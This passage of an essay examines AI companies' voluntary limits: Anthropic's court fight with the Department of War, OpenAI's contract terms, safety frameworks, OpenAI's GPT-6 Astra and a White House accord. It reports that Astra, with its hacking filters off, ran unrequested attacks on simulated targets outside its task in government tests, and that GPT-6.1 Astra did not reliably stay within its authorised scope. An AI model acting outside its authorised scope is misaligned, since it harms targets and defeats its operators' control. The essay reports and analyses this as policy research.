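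Both rulings are in force. Lin's injunction blocks the first designation and related actions by other agencies, but the second designation still lets the department exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request. They warned that developers will avoid setting safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to exclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026),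 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### OpenAI's terms with the same department

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within a day of Hegseth's announcement. It claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clauses, so readers can compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's.

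| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans at home, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Ways to check | None | OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers with its own filters, and its security-cleared staff are involved |

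OpenAI's terms are weaker on weapons because they require human control over a weapon only if the department's own policy does. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. It also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they run only in the cloud. That rules out a drone that carries the model on board, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a drone with a radio link.

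The first version of the surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Based on what had come out over the first weekend, Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim to have prevented mass surveillance "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI added the ban on intentional surveillance, which covers purchased data and so deals with much of Amodei's complaint. It also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. But the word "intentionally" leaves out one of Anthropic's worries, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user meant it to.

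OpenAI is much better placed to notice a breach, although its filters have to detect surveillance from individual requests, which may look like ordinary data analysis. If it finds a breach, its remedy is to end the contract, which any company would think hard about doing after what happened to Anthropic.

The ideal contract would combine Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's access. Even that contract would bind only one supplier, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that he could choose from many others.

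### How a safety framework works

Companies have made a different kind of promise about dangerous capabilities. A safety framework, of the sort that developers agreed to publish at the Seoul summit, usually works in four steps:

1. The company names an ability that worries it, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for that ability.
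3. If the model has the ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company adds stated safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft.
4. If the safeguards are not ready, it delays the release or stops development.

Anthropic went through the first three steps in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model passed its threshold for biological and similar weapons, so it released the model with stricter filters and security, although it had not established that the model passed the threshold. Only the fourth step resembles a ban, and only that step can make a company lose its place among the leaders.

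Anthropic weakened that step in 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February, the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum. It dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Instead, the new version relies on published risk reports and safety plans. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already had a similar exception that let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

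A serious argument for this change is that if one company stops while the others carry on, the others will build the dangerous model anyway, and the company that cared most about safety will have less influence over it. But every company in a close race can use the same argument, so a pause that depends on having a big lead will almost never happen when it is most needed. Anthropic also judges for itself how big its lead is.

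Within a few days, Anthropic had kept a ban on two uses, even though it lost a major customer as a result, and had loosened a promise about capabilities. I think this reflects a difference in business risk more than inconsistency. Refusing the two uses put some contracts at risk, whereas a long pause could threaten the whole business.

### Astra passes the highest threshold

OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. For hacking, a model is Critical if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

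On 7 August 2026, less than a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra posed a Critical cybersecurity risk. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

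On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and two days later it began releasing the model. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI says it plans to widen access and loosen those restrictions for some users.

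The threshold delayed work and restricted the product, but it did not stop OpenAI from building or selling a model with the most dangerous level of ability it had defined. The public depends on OpenAI's filters for protection. When AISI tested an early version of the model with the hacking filters switched off, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for, on simulated targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 per cent.

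OpenAI was stricter with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In late September it shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The problem was the model's behaviour more than its ability, and companies have a commercial reason to care about such behaviour because few customers want an agent that ignores instructions. Shelving the release was still expensive, and no law required it. Outsiders cannot tell how bad the test results were or what results would lead OpenAI to release the model.

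### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026).

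The accord could improve on the frameworks if the auditors are independent and publish what they find, because companies have mostly checked themselves until now. But an auditor can only compare a company's conduct with a standard, and each company still writes its own thresholds. An auditor in February could have confirmed that Anthropic had followed its procedure for changing its policy, but this would not have stopped the company from dropping its pledge to pause.

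### Do voluntary limits lead to laws?

Supporters of voluntary limits say these limits make legislation easier, because companies find out which rules are workable, lawmakers copy those rules, and firms that already comply have less reason to resist. California's law on frontier models is the best evidence for this view, since it made safety frameworks, previously voluntary, a legal duty. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

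Critics think the promises take the place of laws, because a government under pressure to act can point to what companies have already agreed to do. The White House accord fits this criticism well. Trump signed it about two weeks after saying that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The facial recognition promises are weaker evidence, because although Congress passed no law after them, it might not have passed one without them either.

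Voluntary limits probably make it easier to pass laws about testing and disclosure, but there is little sign that they lead to prohibitions. Lawmakers have copied companies' procedures, such as writing a framework, testing models and reporting the results, but not the promise to stop. Anthropic weakened its version of that promise less than two months after California's law took effect. For bans on uses, companies have sometimes copied lawmakers, as when OpenAI put the EU's wording into its own policy.

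Companies' own bans are least able to replace a law when the customer is the government. Anthropic's refusal did not make it illegal for a government agency to buy Americans' location records and analyse them with another company's model. Congress could forbid that regardless of which company supplied the software.
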